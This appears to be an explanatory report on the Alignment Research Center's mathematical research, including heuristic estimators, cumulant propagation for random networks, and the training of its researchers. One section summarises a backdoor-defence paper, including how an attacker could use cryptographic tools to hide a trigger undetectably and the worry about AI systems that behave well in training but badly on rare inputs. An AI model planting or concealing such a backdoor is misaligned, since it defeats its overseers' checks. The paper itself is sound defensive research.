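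Winer came to the Riemann zeta function, the central object of analytic number theory, through physics. Three of his talks in 2023 connected it with the spectral form factor, which measures how a quantum system's energies are related. The zeros of the zeta function control how the primes are spread out, and the gaps between these zeros closely resemble the gaps between energies in a chaotic quantum system. A physicist can learn a fair amount about the zeta function from this resemblance, but that is not the same as training in number theory. Winer spoke about the material mostly to physicists.

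So the careers of people whose training is on record give the claim no support, though it could still be true of others. Three of the seven people without a recorded field (Xu, Matolcsi and Wilson Wu) have been on ARC's staff, and Xu mentions only his alignment research in his forum profile. The group with recorded training is also small. If one in ten researchers in some larger field were analytic number theorists, a random group of 11 would contain none about 31% of the time. The careers show that ARC was not mainly a group of analytic number theorists, but it may have included an occasional one, and people with other training may have borrowed their methods.

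### How outside academics take part

Academics can contribute to ARC's research without leaving their universities. Some visit, some work with ARC's researchers from their own departments, and the fellows ARC supervises may bring in outside researchers with relevant expertise. The largest known such arrangement is with Aaronson's group at the University of Texas at Austin.

In April 2025, Aaronson announced in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* a grant from Open Philanthropy to hire students and postdocs for theoretical research on alignment. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* lists the grant as $1.65 million over three years. The money goes to the university, not through ARC. Aaronson hoped the group would also act as a "consulting shop" to which anyone in alignment could bring a problem in theoretical computer science. He already had two doctoral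 students and several undergraduates working on such research, and he said he and some of his students were working closely with ARC.

This seems to be an informal collaboration. Aaronson describes no contract or agreed division of the work, and ARC is only one of the organisations his group might help. His list of topics includes cryptographic backdoors and how models behave on unfamiliar kinds of data, as well as the interpretability research closest to ARC's. The group was still growing several months later, when Aaronson invited applications in *Theory and AI Alignment* for new doctoral places and for two-year postdoctoral fellowships starting in autumn 2026.

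ARC gained a source of recruits as well as advice. Aaronson's April announcement included a call from Neyman for graduate students and postdocs to visit ARC, and Aaronson encouraged readers with the right background to apply. One of his own students, Li, went that summer. Li works mainly on a class of search problems called TFNP, in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. For example, if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole, but finding them might require checking a great many holes. ARC's matching sampling principle leaves a similar gap between the existence of an explanation and the ability to find it.

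Li lists two projects from his summer visit to ARC. He worked on a foundation in complexity theory for the matching sampling principle, and this work used his training directly. He also worked on an experimental project, developing algorithms meant to detect when a small recurrent neural network reaches an output by an unusual route. Little in his earlier publications would have prepared him for that project.

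Lincoln's specialism matches a different part of the principle. According to Boston University, she works on average-case fine-grained complexity. Researchers in fine-grained complexity study differences in running time that coarser theories ignore, such as n² steps versus n³, and "average-case" means that they consider typical inputs instead of the worst ones. The matching sampling principle also involves comparing running times closely, and it allows an estimator to fail on unusual cases. Lincoln's interest in safety is a less obvious match. She told the Future of Life Institute, in *Andrea Lincoln*, that she favours approaches with provable guarantees, and a heuristic argument is by definition weaker than a proof.

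Some collaborators came from statistics and physics. In *About Me*, Benton describes doctoral research in Oxford's statistics department on the theory of diffusion models, which generate images and other data by learning to remove noise. He worked at ARC on formalizing heuristic arguments and later joined Anthropic. A physicist who spent two weeks at ARC in December 2025 recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that the group picked small problems to suit the physicist's background in statistical physics. Much of the physicist's day-to-day work was arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

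Winer suggested that visit to Berkeley over dinner, when he was giving a talk at Yale, where the physicist worked. The two had previously talked at a workshop on AI and physics in New York. Computer scientists heard about ARC through Aaronson's blog, and physicists through Winer's talks. Someone in another field, such as analytic number theory, may never have met anyone from ARC.

In his account for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer says the search for estimators that match sampling is particularly easy for academics to take on. He thinks it divides naturally into separate problems because each academic community has its own class of functions it understands well. He imagines asking one academic to extend ARC's method from simple networks to transformers (the networks behind today's language models), another to consider Turing machines, and a third to work on something odd from condensed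 matter physics. These would be more than exercises, he says, because ARC still learns something new from every architecture it tries.

Such problems are convenient to hand out because outsiders can check whether an estimator beats sampling without sharing ARC's views about AI or understanding the rest of its plan.

ARC cannot yet hand out its work on real-world data in the same way. Its estimators usually assume that inputs come from a specified distribution, such as a Gaussian. Nobody can specify the distribution of questions people will ask a chatbot, so ARC has to learn about it from examples, without relying on examples of the model's own behaviour. In Winer's simplest case, the input comes from a Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean. A researcher would use T samples to estimate the mean, then calculate the function's average over the resulting Gaussian from how the function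 works. The expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/T, as with ordinary sampling, but is smaller by a constant factor.

With realistic data, the researcher must also decide what to assume about the distribution before seeing any examples. ARC had spent very little time on such problems when Winer wrote. He says these problems require too much background to give to others for now, but he doesn't think this has to be the case. He expects that with some work ARC could separate out pieces for its friends in academia.

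The question of what an AI system should be aligned to is even harder to share with visiting researchers. Winer calls it the most neglected part of the agenda. He says that working on it productively requires a strong understanding of how ARC's methods would operate and at least a decent knowledge of alignment research generally, and few people have both. A complexity theorist or physicist visiting for ten weeks is unlikely to arrive with either.

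## Number theory and theoretical computer science in the papers of 2022 to 2025

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) took many of their examples from number theory and most of their methods from theoretical computer science and probability. Most of the number theory is elementary. The later papers require knowledge of computational complexity, learning theory and cryptography, but almost no knowledge of primes.

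### Fermat's last theorem and other examples

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues worked through Fermat's last theorem as well as the twin primes. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Its proof is long, but a heuristic argument for it takes only a few lines.

Let a be the larger number on the left of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Then aⁿ + bⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range that contains aⁿ whole numbers. For a given a, there are a numbers of the form aⁿ + bⁿ in this range and about (2^(1/n) − 1)·a nth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for that a is roughly (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2). The sum of this over all a is finite when n is 4 or more. The estimated probability that any solution exists is 2.8% for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5 and 0.005% for all larger n together. After checking a modest number of small cases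 by hand, one can be 99.99% confident that no solutions exist.

For n = 3 the sum is infinite, so the same argument gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, which is wrong. Experiment does not reveal the error quickly, because the sum grows so slowly that one would expect only about three solutions among numbers up to a million, with a 5% chance of finding none. The estimate fails because an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one. Mathematicians can show that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none. The estimate then drops from 1 to 0. A student could make the first estimate, but finding the identity takes a good deal of number theory, so in this example training in number theory matters more for correcting the estimate than for making it.

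The uncorrected argument is usually right when it predicts a few solutions. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

Other examples came from cryptography and physics. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If one presumes independence throughout, the probability that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the physics example, 15 balls move on a frictionless pool table. Their positions and velocities make up 60 numbers, but if the balls are independent of one another, following the four numbers that describe a single ball is enough.

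### The survey of unsolved problems

To find out how often such arguments are available, Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. About 30% follow from the Cramér model, which treats each whole number x above 1 as prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. About 6% follow from the kind of argument used above for Fermat's equation. Many of the rest need an argument specific to the problem.

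The exceptions were mostly statements in advanced language, or arguments that are hard to assess without expertise in number theory. Christiano and colleagues thought an expert could probably argue for more than 90%. They attributed the gap between the two figures, about 16 of the 105 pages, to expertise they lacked. They evidently knew enough number theory to deal with most of the famous open problems at an elementary level, but did not regard themselves as specialists. The career records agree, listing none of the three as a number theorist.

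The percentages are too rough to show much else. The same three people came up with the arguments and judged whether they were convincing, and the 90% is their guess about what somebody else could do. They warned readers not to take the estimates too seriously, because without a formal definition of a heuristic argument they had no good way to limit their own bias.

Christiano and colleagues credited a 2012 blog post by Terence Tao, which used the same reasoning to justify the ABC conjecture, an open problem about the prime factors of numbers that satisfy a + b = c. Besides the presumption of independence, Tao gave an "advanced heuristic" for events with an obvious link, which treats them as independent after accounting for whatever links them. Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could apply both rules, so it could not rely on a mathematician's sense of which links are obvious.

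### Boolean circuits

That aim turns a question about mathematical practice into one about computation. Like a proof checker, a heuristic estimator only has to process the arguments it receives, not find them. The difference between finding a solution and checking one is one of the main subjects of complexity theory.

Christiano and colleagues proposed a test using boolean circuits, which are built from gates such as AND and OR. The task is to estimate the probability that a circuit's final output is 1 when every input bit is a fair coin flip. Circuits avoid the abstractions and the statements about infinitely many numbers that complicate number theory. They hoped that circuits would lead to general heuristic arguments, just as propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", leads to the richer logic that mathematicians use.

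A small example shows the difficulty:

(a AND b) AND (a AND c)

With fair random bits, a AND b equals 1 with probability 1/4, and so does a AND c. If the two were independent, both would equal 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But the output is 1 exactly when a, b and c are all 1, which has probability 1/8. The estimate is half the true value because both gates use a. If a is 0, both gates output 0. If a is 1, each gate independently outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so the correct calculation is 1/2 × (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/8. This is Tao's advanced heuristic, with a as the link between the gates. A heuristic argument for this circuit would only need to include the fact that the gates share an input, and the estimator would have to revise 1/16 to 1/8 in response.

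Many gates in a large circuit share inputs. A circuit with 1,000 gates has 499,500 pairs of gates that might be linked, and far more groups of three or four. An estimator cannot track all of them, so it needs arguments that identify which ones matter and a sensible default for the rest.

Setting unknown covariances to 0 by default can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, and nobody has worked out the covariance of X and Z. If an estimator sets it to 0, its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which assumes that X and Z are linked only through Y and gives an estimate of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues could repair this simple case but did not know how to do the same for larger groups of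 variables without making the algorithm exponentially slower.

The requirements of linearity and respect for proofs conflict here. Linearity means that the estimate for a sum equals the sum of the estimates. Respect for proofs means that if someone proves a quantity is at least 0, the estimate should be at least 0 as well. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would not help much, because it throws away the information that went into the estimate and can break linearity. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes the ninth chapter of Neyman's thesis as taking up these two requirements, again for boolean circuits.

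Combining arguments is another difficulty. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues studied networks of points joined by one-way links, each with a numerical weight. They wanted to estimate the total weight of all the round trips that visit every point once, where a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its links. One argument used the links leaving each point and another used the links entering each point, and their estimates could differ greatly. They combined the two arguments by presuming independence again. The combined estimate was better than either one on many networks, but when a few links had most of the weight, it was worse than a crude estimate from the average weight alone.

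The estimate failed because it was based on a model in which links are picked at random in proportion to their weight, so the same heavy link is often picked twice. A selection with a repeated link can include neither a link out of every point nor a link into every point, so the two conditions tended to fail together. Correcting for repeats usually made the combined estimate better than either of the originals. The setting comes from graph theory, but the correction is ordinary conditional probability. The authors found it by asking why their estimate had failed.

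### A law of iterated expectations

The 2024 paper on iterated expectations added the requirement that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable. Its main example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before calculating any of them, a reasonable guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. The sixth decimal digit of √101 turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. For √102 it is 4, which returns the estimate to 90. After all 20 calculations, the estimate equals the true total, 78.

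Someone who has seen only the first digit should have no idea whether the next one will raise or lower the estimate. If they could predict that it would fall, they should have lowered it already. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The requirement is then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The best current guess of a later, better-informed estimate is the current estimate. The law of iterated expectations in probability theory is an almost identical rule for averages. Christiano and colleagues also adapted a stronger rule, which requires the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated with the estimates of other quantities.

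These rules are hard to use in a search for an estimator. A program could satisfy the first, even if it reasoned badly, by recognising any question about its own future estimates and returning its current estimate. The rules also concern the estimator's guesses about its own output, so they are little help to someone who does not yet have an estimator.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that averages errors over many similar problems. They borrowed multiaccuracy from research on algorithmic fairness, where a predictor is multiaccurate if it passes each of a given set of statistical tests for bias. Suppose someone estimates 2c₁ + 3c₂ as 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent and have mean 0. The error, 2c₁, averages zero, but anyone who knows c₁ can predict it exactly, so the estimate fails the test for c₁.

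This version had problems in both of the paper's case studies. In the first, on the average product of several Gaussian variables, the authors proved that computing a linear estimator that passes even a small, simple set of tests is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Complexity theorists generally believe no fast algorithm can do this.

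The second case study was the permanent of a matrix. Calculating it directly means taking every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products. A 20-by-20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. The authors used linear regression to build an estimator that passed three tests, but it sometimes gave a negative permanent for a matrix of positive numbers. A more natural estimator avoided this but failed the tests. They concluded that averaging over problems was unlikely to give the definition they wanted. They had taken the requirement from probability theory, and one of their main reasons for abandoning this form of it came from complexity theory.

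### Backdoor defence

The paper with the most theoretical computer science is not directly about heuristic estimators. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can spot the trigger. Their interest came from a similar danger, an AI system that behaves well in training and badly on rare inputs. The paper appeared at ITCS, a conference on theoretical computer science, in 2025. It defines a game:

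1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class. The function returns 0 or 1.
2. A referee draws the trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f\*, from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

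The trigger has to be random, because if the attacker could choose it, f and f\* could be interchangeable, and the defender could do no better than guess.

A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, and otherwise cannot. The VC dimension, a measure from learning theory, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. If it is 1,000, the attacker must be limited to changing far fewer than one input in 1,000 for the defender to win this reliably.

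The defender wins by learning the function again from a small sample and predicting its value on the suspicious input. A small sample will probably miss all the inputs the attacker changed, so the prediction will probably match the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

That strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues showed that a fast defence exists whenever a fast learning algorithm does. For general circuits of reasonable size, they showed that no fast defence exists if two standard cryptographic tools do, because an attacker with both can hide the trigger completely. One tool is a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert. The other scrambles circuits so that nobody can quickly tell which of two equivalent circuits a scrambled one came from.

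Decision trees are an easier case. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits that ends at a leaf marked 0 or 1. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the questions leading to the answer and flag the input if there are too many.

This works because a leaf d questions deep receives a fraction 2^-d of all inputs. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf d₁ questions deep in the original tree and one d₂ questions deep in the altered tree. The trees then disagree on every input that gives the same answers as the trigger to all those questions, which is at least a fraction 2^-(d₁+d₂) of inputs. If the attacker may change only 2^-60 of the inputs, at least one of the two leaves must be 30 or more questions deep. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching a leaf that deep. Reaching such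 a leaf therefore almost always means that the defender has the altered tree and its trigger.

Christiano and colleagues called this defence mechanistic because it examines how the tree reaches its answer without running the tree on any other input. It is a small, proven case of what ARC hopes to do with neural networks. They had few other examples and pointed out that a simple version of the idea fails for boolean formulas, where an attacker can write the altered formula so that nothing unusual happens at any single gate.

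### The no-coincidence principle and its computational form

All of this work assumes that there are explanations to find, an assumption Timothy Gowers stated as the no-coincidence principle in 2023. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that most practising mathematicians and physicists believe some form of the principle, although physicists have no name for it.

Christiano and colleagues had made a similar claim in 2022, with an example from number theory. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. Of the 24 odd primes below 100, 13 leave remainder 3 and 11 leave remainder 1. The explanation, which came many decades later, is that the even split applies to the primes and their powers taken together. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves must leave remainder 3 more often.

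The authors believed that mathematicians had adequately explained most of the well-studied patterns of this kind, with either a proof or a heuristic explanation. They doubted that the failures had been forgotten, since a pattern that nobody could explain would be famous. But they observed that mathematicians avoid subjects without enough structure for proofs. If mathematicians also avoid subjects where heuristic explanations are hard to find, the record will overstate how often such patterns can be explained.

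The principle needs more care for a finite circuit, because an explanation of a sort always exists. If a circuit with 100 input bits always outputs 1, trying all 2^100 inputs proves it. Christiano and colleagues considered this a bad explanation, because it replaces one surprising fact with 2^100 separate ones. They suggested judging an explanation by how likely it makes the fact, with a penalty for its length.

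ARC later turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose input can always be recovered from their output. It concerns a property that random reversible circuits almost never have. ARC conjectures that a fast checking algorithm would accept any circuit with this property when given a short piece of advice suited to that circuit, but would reject nearly all random circuits whatever the advice.

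Complexity theory explains the conjecture's odd wording. The property is a claim about every possible input. If every true claim of that kind, and no false one, had a short certificate that an algorithm could check quickly, the problem classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC's conjecture is weaker because it lets the checking algorithm wrongly accept some circuits, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones. Number theory inspired the principle, but proving or refuting this version will require knowledge of circuits and pseudorandomness.

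### Subject matter, methods and training

| Work | Fields that supplied examples | Fields that supplied methods | What a reader should study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of independence (2022) | Number theory, graph theory, cryptography, physics | Probability, logic, complexity theory | Undergraduate probability, elementary number theory, an introduction to complexity |
| Iterated expectations (2024) | Arithmetic, Gaussian variables, matrices | Probability, algorithmic fairness, complexity theory | Graduate probability, including conditional expectation; counting complexity |
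| Neyman's thesis, chapter 9 (2024) | Boolean circuits | Logic and complexity theory | Circuits and proof systems |
| Backdoor defence (2024) | Decision trees and circuits | Learning theory and cryptography | A course in each |
| No-coincidence conjecture (2025) | Reversible circuits | Complexity theory | NP, coNP and pseudorandomness |

Number theory appears only among the examples. Christiano and colleagues used the Cramér model, a method from number theory, in their survey, but they did not want to build it into an estimator. They wanted a good estimator to be able to derive it from simpler rules that would also work for circuits and pool balls.

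In the backdoor paper, Christiano and colleagues took their definition of efficient learning from *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory*, by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, and cited *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, by Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell, for the style of argument behind their result on circuits. According to Aaronson, Vazirani was also Christiano's doctoral adviser, so in this case a tool in the paper does match an author's training.

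The mathematics in a paper often doesn't match its authors' backgrounds. The 2022 paper discusses the consistency of the standard axioms of set theory, which its authors saw as the best candidate for a true statement with no heuristic explanation. The passage also covers inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets so large that the axioms cannot prove they exist. This might suggest that one of the authors was a set theorist, but ARC's known set theorist, Hilton, was not an author. He was the corresponding author of the backdoor paper, which uses learning theory and cryptography but no set theory.

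Shared authorship makes it even harder to infer a researcher's background from a paper. Both 2024 papers list their authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who proved what. People who were not authors also helped. Thomas Read found the boolean formula that defeats the simple mechanistic defence and helped with the proofs, and Robinson, a former doctoral student in algebraic number theory, contributed to the early stages of the backdoor project.

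## Probability and statistical physics in the estimators of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) relied mainly on probability and borrowed from statistical physics to organise long calculations. Their most complete result is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a wide neural network with random weights using less computation than sampling. ARC had published the basic method in 2022, about three years before the physicist Winer appeared among its collaborators.

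### From general rules to small errors

In earlier papers, ARC's researchers asked what rules any heuristic estimator should obey. When ARC set out to outperform sampling, they had to ask how large an estimator's error was and how much computation it would take to reduce it.

A calculation from the 2024 paper on iterated expectations shows the difference. For four jointly Gaussian variables with mean 0, the average of their product is

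E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃,

where Σ₁₂ is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂. There is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. With 20 variables there are 654,729,075 terms. Christiano and colleagues, who used this problem to test their rules, chose it partly because it contains the main difficulty of estimating the average output of a circuit built from additions and multiplications.

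Someone who only wants to beat sampling can keep just the terms that are usually large and show that the rest add up to less than a sampler's error. This involves probability, to find the usual size of a term, and computer science, to decide whether the term is worth computing.

### Carrying a distribution through a network

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to multilayer perceptrons. Their networks have n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. The activation function, applied to each coordinate, is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The task is to estimate the average of each output over these random inputs, given a network's weights.

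A sampler would run the network on 1/ε² random inputs to get a squared error of about ε², and each run takes about n² operations per layer. Cumulant propagation works with cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution, and never runs the network on an input. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all 0 for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

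Cumulants also have a direct connection with the presumption of independence. For two variables,

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + κ(X, Y),

where κ(X, Y) is their second-order cumulant, or covariance. Setting it to 0 gives the presumption of independence. Someone who later points out a link between X and Y is in effect supplying a value for κ(X, Y). Higher-order cumulants do the same for links among three or more variables that the pairs do not account for.

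The algorithm takes a maximum order K and proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the input. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each matrix multiplication, it updates the cumulants exactly. If the weights are W, the means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. A third-order cumulant needs three copies of W, a fourth-order one needs four, and so on.
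3. At each activation function, it estimates the new cumulants from the old ones, dropping terms that are too small to matter.
4. After the last matrix multiplication, it returns the means.

The method works because each neuron receives a weighted sum of many numbers. Such a sum is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so its higher-order cumulants are small and the algorithm loses little accuracy by ignoring most of them. The covariance between two neurons is also small, typically around 1/√n at width n, or 0.06 at width 256. With one hidden layer, the inputs to the activation function are exactly Gaussian, and the algorithm's answer is exact.

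Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, gives these examples of heuristic assumptions: presuming independence, treating a distribution as Gaussian, and treating a function as a low-degree polynomial. Cumulant propagation uses all three.

### A calculation with ReLU

The activation function is the difficult step because ReLU is not a polynomial, and there is no simple rule for its effect on cumulants. Wu and colleagues replace it with a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials suited to the Gaussian. The first few Hermite polynomials are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. If z is a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different ones has an average of 0, so each term of the series can be handled separately. For ReLU the series begins

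ReLU(z) ≈ 0.3989 + 0.5z + 0.1995(z² − 1).

The first number, 0.3989, is 1/√(2π), the average of ReLU over a standard Gaussian.

Suppose two neurons receive standard Gaussian inputs with correlation 0.1. To find the covariance of their outputs, write c₁, c₂ and so on for the Hermite coefficients of ReLU. These are the numbers in the series before division by k!, so c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.3989. The covariance is the sum of cₖ²·0.1ᵏ/k! over all k from 1 upwards. The first two terms give

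0.5² × 0.1 + ½ × 0.3989² × 0.1² = 0.025 + 0.000796 = 0.025796.

The exact value, 0.0257964, is the same to six decimal places. The third term is 0 and the fourth is less than one millionth.

When K is 2, the algorithm keeps only the first term, 0.025, which is about 3% too low. This is accurate enough for the algorithm's purpose because correlations shrink as the network gets wider, and the second term shrinks faster than the first.

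The same shortcut fails for the variance of a single neuron's output. A variance is the covariance of a variable with itself, so the correlation is 1 and its powers do not shrink. The first term gives 0.25, but the true variance is 0.3408. The estimate is more than a quarter too low, and making the network wider does not reduce the error. Expanding the square of ReLU as well as ReLU itself fixes this. The average of ReLU(z)² is exactly ½, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.3989² = 0.3408. Wu and colleagues call cumulants calculated from such powers "power cumulants". When K is odd, they also track one number from the next order up. For K = 1, this is the sum of all the variances.

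Wu and colleagues tested whether these details were necessary by running the algorithm without them. Its error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and it could no longer compete with sampling. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the group found the details only because its goal was to outperform sampling.

### Running time and accuracy

For a network of width n, sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time of order n/ε². The theorem holds as the width grows, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². For larger errors, they prove only that cumulant propagation matches sampling.

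The table shows where the saving comes from. It leaves out constant factors and the number of layers.

| Maximum order K | Squared error | Time for cumulant propagation | Time for sampling to reach the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

For K = 3 and K = 4, the table shows a saving of a factor of n², but the theorem guarantees only a factor of n because K has to be a whole number. For an error just below 1/n², K = 2 is not accurate enough, and K = 3 takes n³ operations where sampling would take about n⁴.

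The running times for K = 3 and K = 4 also depend on storing the cumulants compactly. A full table of third-order cumulants has n³ entries, and multiplying it by the weights takes about n⁴ operations. Wu and colleagues store the table as a product of smaller pieces, which gives the same answer about n times faster when n is large. This kind of speedup is familiar in computer science, and without it the theorem would guarantee only that the method matches sampling.

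ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem does not cover the networks in the main experiments. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof with more work. They tested ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They approximated the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was mostly between 10 and 100, and sometimes over 100. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

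The algorithm becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, which roughly fits their measurements. If so, doubling the number of layers doubles the error for K = 1 but multiplies it by 16 for K = 4. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, raising K can make the algorithm's estimate worse.

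These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says its algorithms often do worse than sampling when compared by running time, because nobody seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware. A good engineer could probably close much of this gap, and ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on the algorithms.

### What came from statistical physics

Physics contributed diagrams for keeping track of the terms. In the ReLU calculation, a diagram has k dots for each neuron, and links pair each dot of one neuron with a dot of the other. Each link stands for the correlation, a factor of 0.1. With two dots per neuron, there are two ways to pair them. Each neuron's series also supplies a factor of 1/2!, so these factors multiply to 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, the ½ in the second term above. The diagrams omit links between two dots of the same neuron because the Hermite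 coefficients already account for them.

Wu and colleagues describe these drawings as essentially the cluster-expansion diagrams of statistical physics, which physicists use to add up the effects of many interactions. Like physicists, Wu and colleagues leave out any diagram that falls into separate pieces. They also allow one link to join three or more dots, which brings cumulants of third and higher order into the calculation.

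They also took a distinction from physics. A quenched average holds the random parts of a system fixed, here the weights, and averages over everything else. They use "annealed average" to mean an average over the weights. Much of the theory of wide random networks concerns averages over weights, but ARC wants to know about one particular network.

The average over all possible weights, called the annealed average, can be very different from the average over inputs for one fixed set of weights. In a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the annealed average of an output is 0, because positive and negative weights are equally likely. For one fixed set of weights, the average over inputs is typically about 0.8 above or below 0. The annealed average doesn't show which, so a researcher who knows the existing theory well could still be solving the wrong problem.

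A physicist would be familiar with both the diagrams and the distinction, but ARC did not need a physicist to discover cumulant propagation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu described it in an appendix to their 2022 paper, for circuits built from additions and multiplications. Others had reached similar results from different starting points. Wu and colleagues trace formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU neuron to Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton in 1999, and a special case of their diagram formula to the statistician Maurice Kendall in 1941. In 2022 Kirsten Fischer and colleagues used a very similar method on small image classifiers, though they concentrated on means and covariances.

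In their proofs, Wu and colleagues use combinatorics to count partitions of sets. They also use representation theory, the algebra of symmetry, to split each table of cumulants into parts that behave simply under rotation. The restriction on how fast ε may shrink uses a definition from cryptography. A reader with graduate-level probability could follow the main argument but would probably have to learn some algebra to check the supplement.

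Winer is one of four joint first authors and may well have brought in the diagrams, but the paper does not list who contributed each step.

### Random products

Before the work on random networks, ARC had studied a geometry problem, which was to find the fraction of points in n-dimensional space that lie on the positive side of all k randomly chosen directions. This fraction is also the probability that all k neurons in a single layer are active. The presumption of independence gives 1/2ᵏ, because half of all points lie on the positive side of each direction. The actual fraction depends on which directions were chosen. For two directions with correlation 0.1, it is 0.2659 instead of 0.25.

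ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats this as one of a family of problems. Each involves estimating the average of a product of k factors, which all depend on the same random input x and each on a random choice of its own. Another problem in the family is counting the solutions of a random logical formula. Each clause of the formula contains three variables or their negations, such as "a or b or not c", and a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. With 10 variables and 40 clauses, presuming that the clauses are independent gives an estimate of 1,024 × (7/8)⁴⁰, or about 4.9 solutions. The estimator has to improve on this by accounting for the variables that clauses share.

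ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time. After each multiplication it simplifies the result, because otherwise the expression would grow exponentially. ARC calls this a deduction–projection estimator, and cumulant propagation has the same form.

In the geometry problem, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) simplifies by keeping a polynomial of degree at most d, where d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². In n = 100 dimensions, with time for 1/ε² = 10,000 samples, d would be 2. Ordinary linear regression is too slow for fitting the polynomial, but ARC found a fast enough method by writing the polynomial in terms of Hermite polynomials.

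For the other problems, ARC has to choose which information to keep. The remaining factors are unknown, but their distribution is known, so ARC can work out which features of the current expression are likely to affect the final average. It does this with eigenvectors, a tool from linear algebra, and keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues. The largest discarded eigenvalue limits the error.

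Finding those directions quickly requires symmetry, and here the methods spread across several fields. ARC published four sets of internal notes:

- Hilton wrote up the geometry problem.
- Wilson Wu wrote up a general version that uses Gelfand pairs, a topic in representation theory, and applies to the logical formulas.
- Wu also wrote up the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s, which has a different kind of symmetry.
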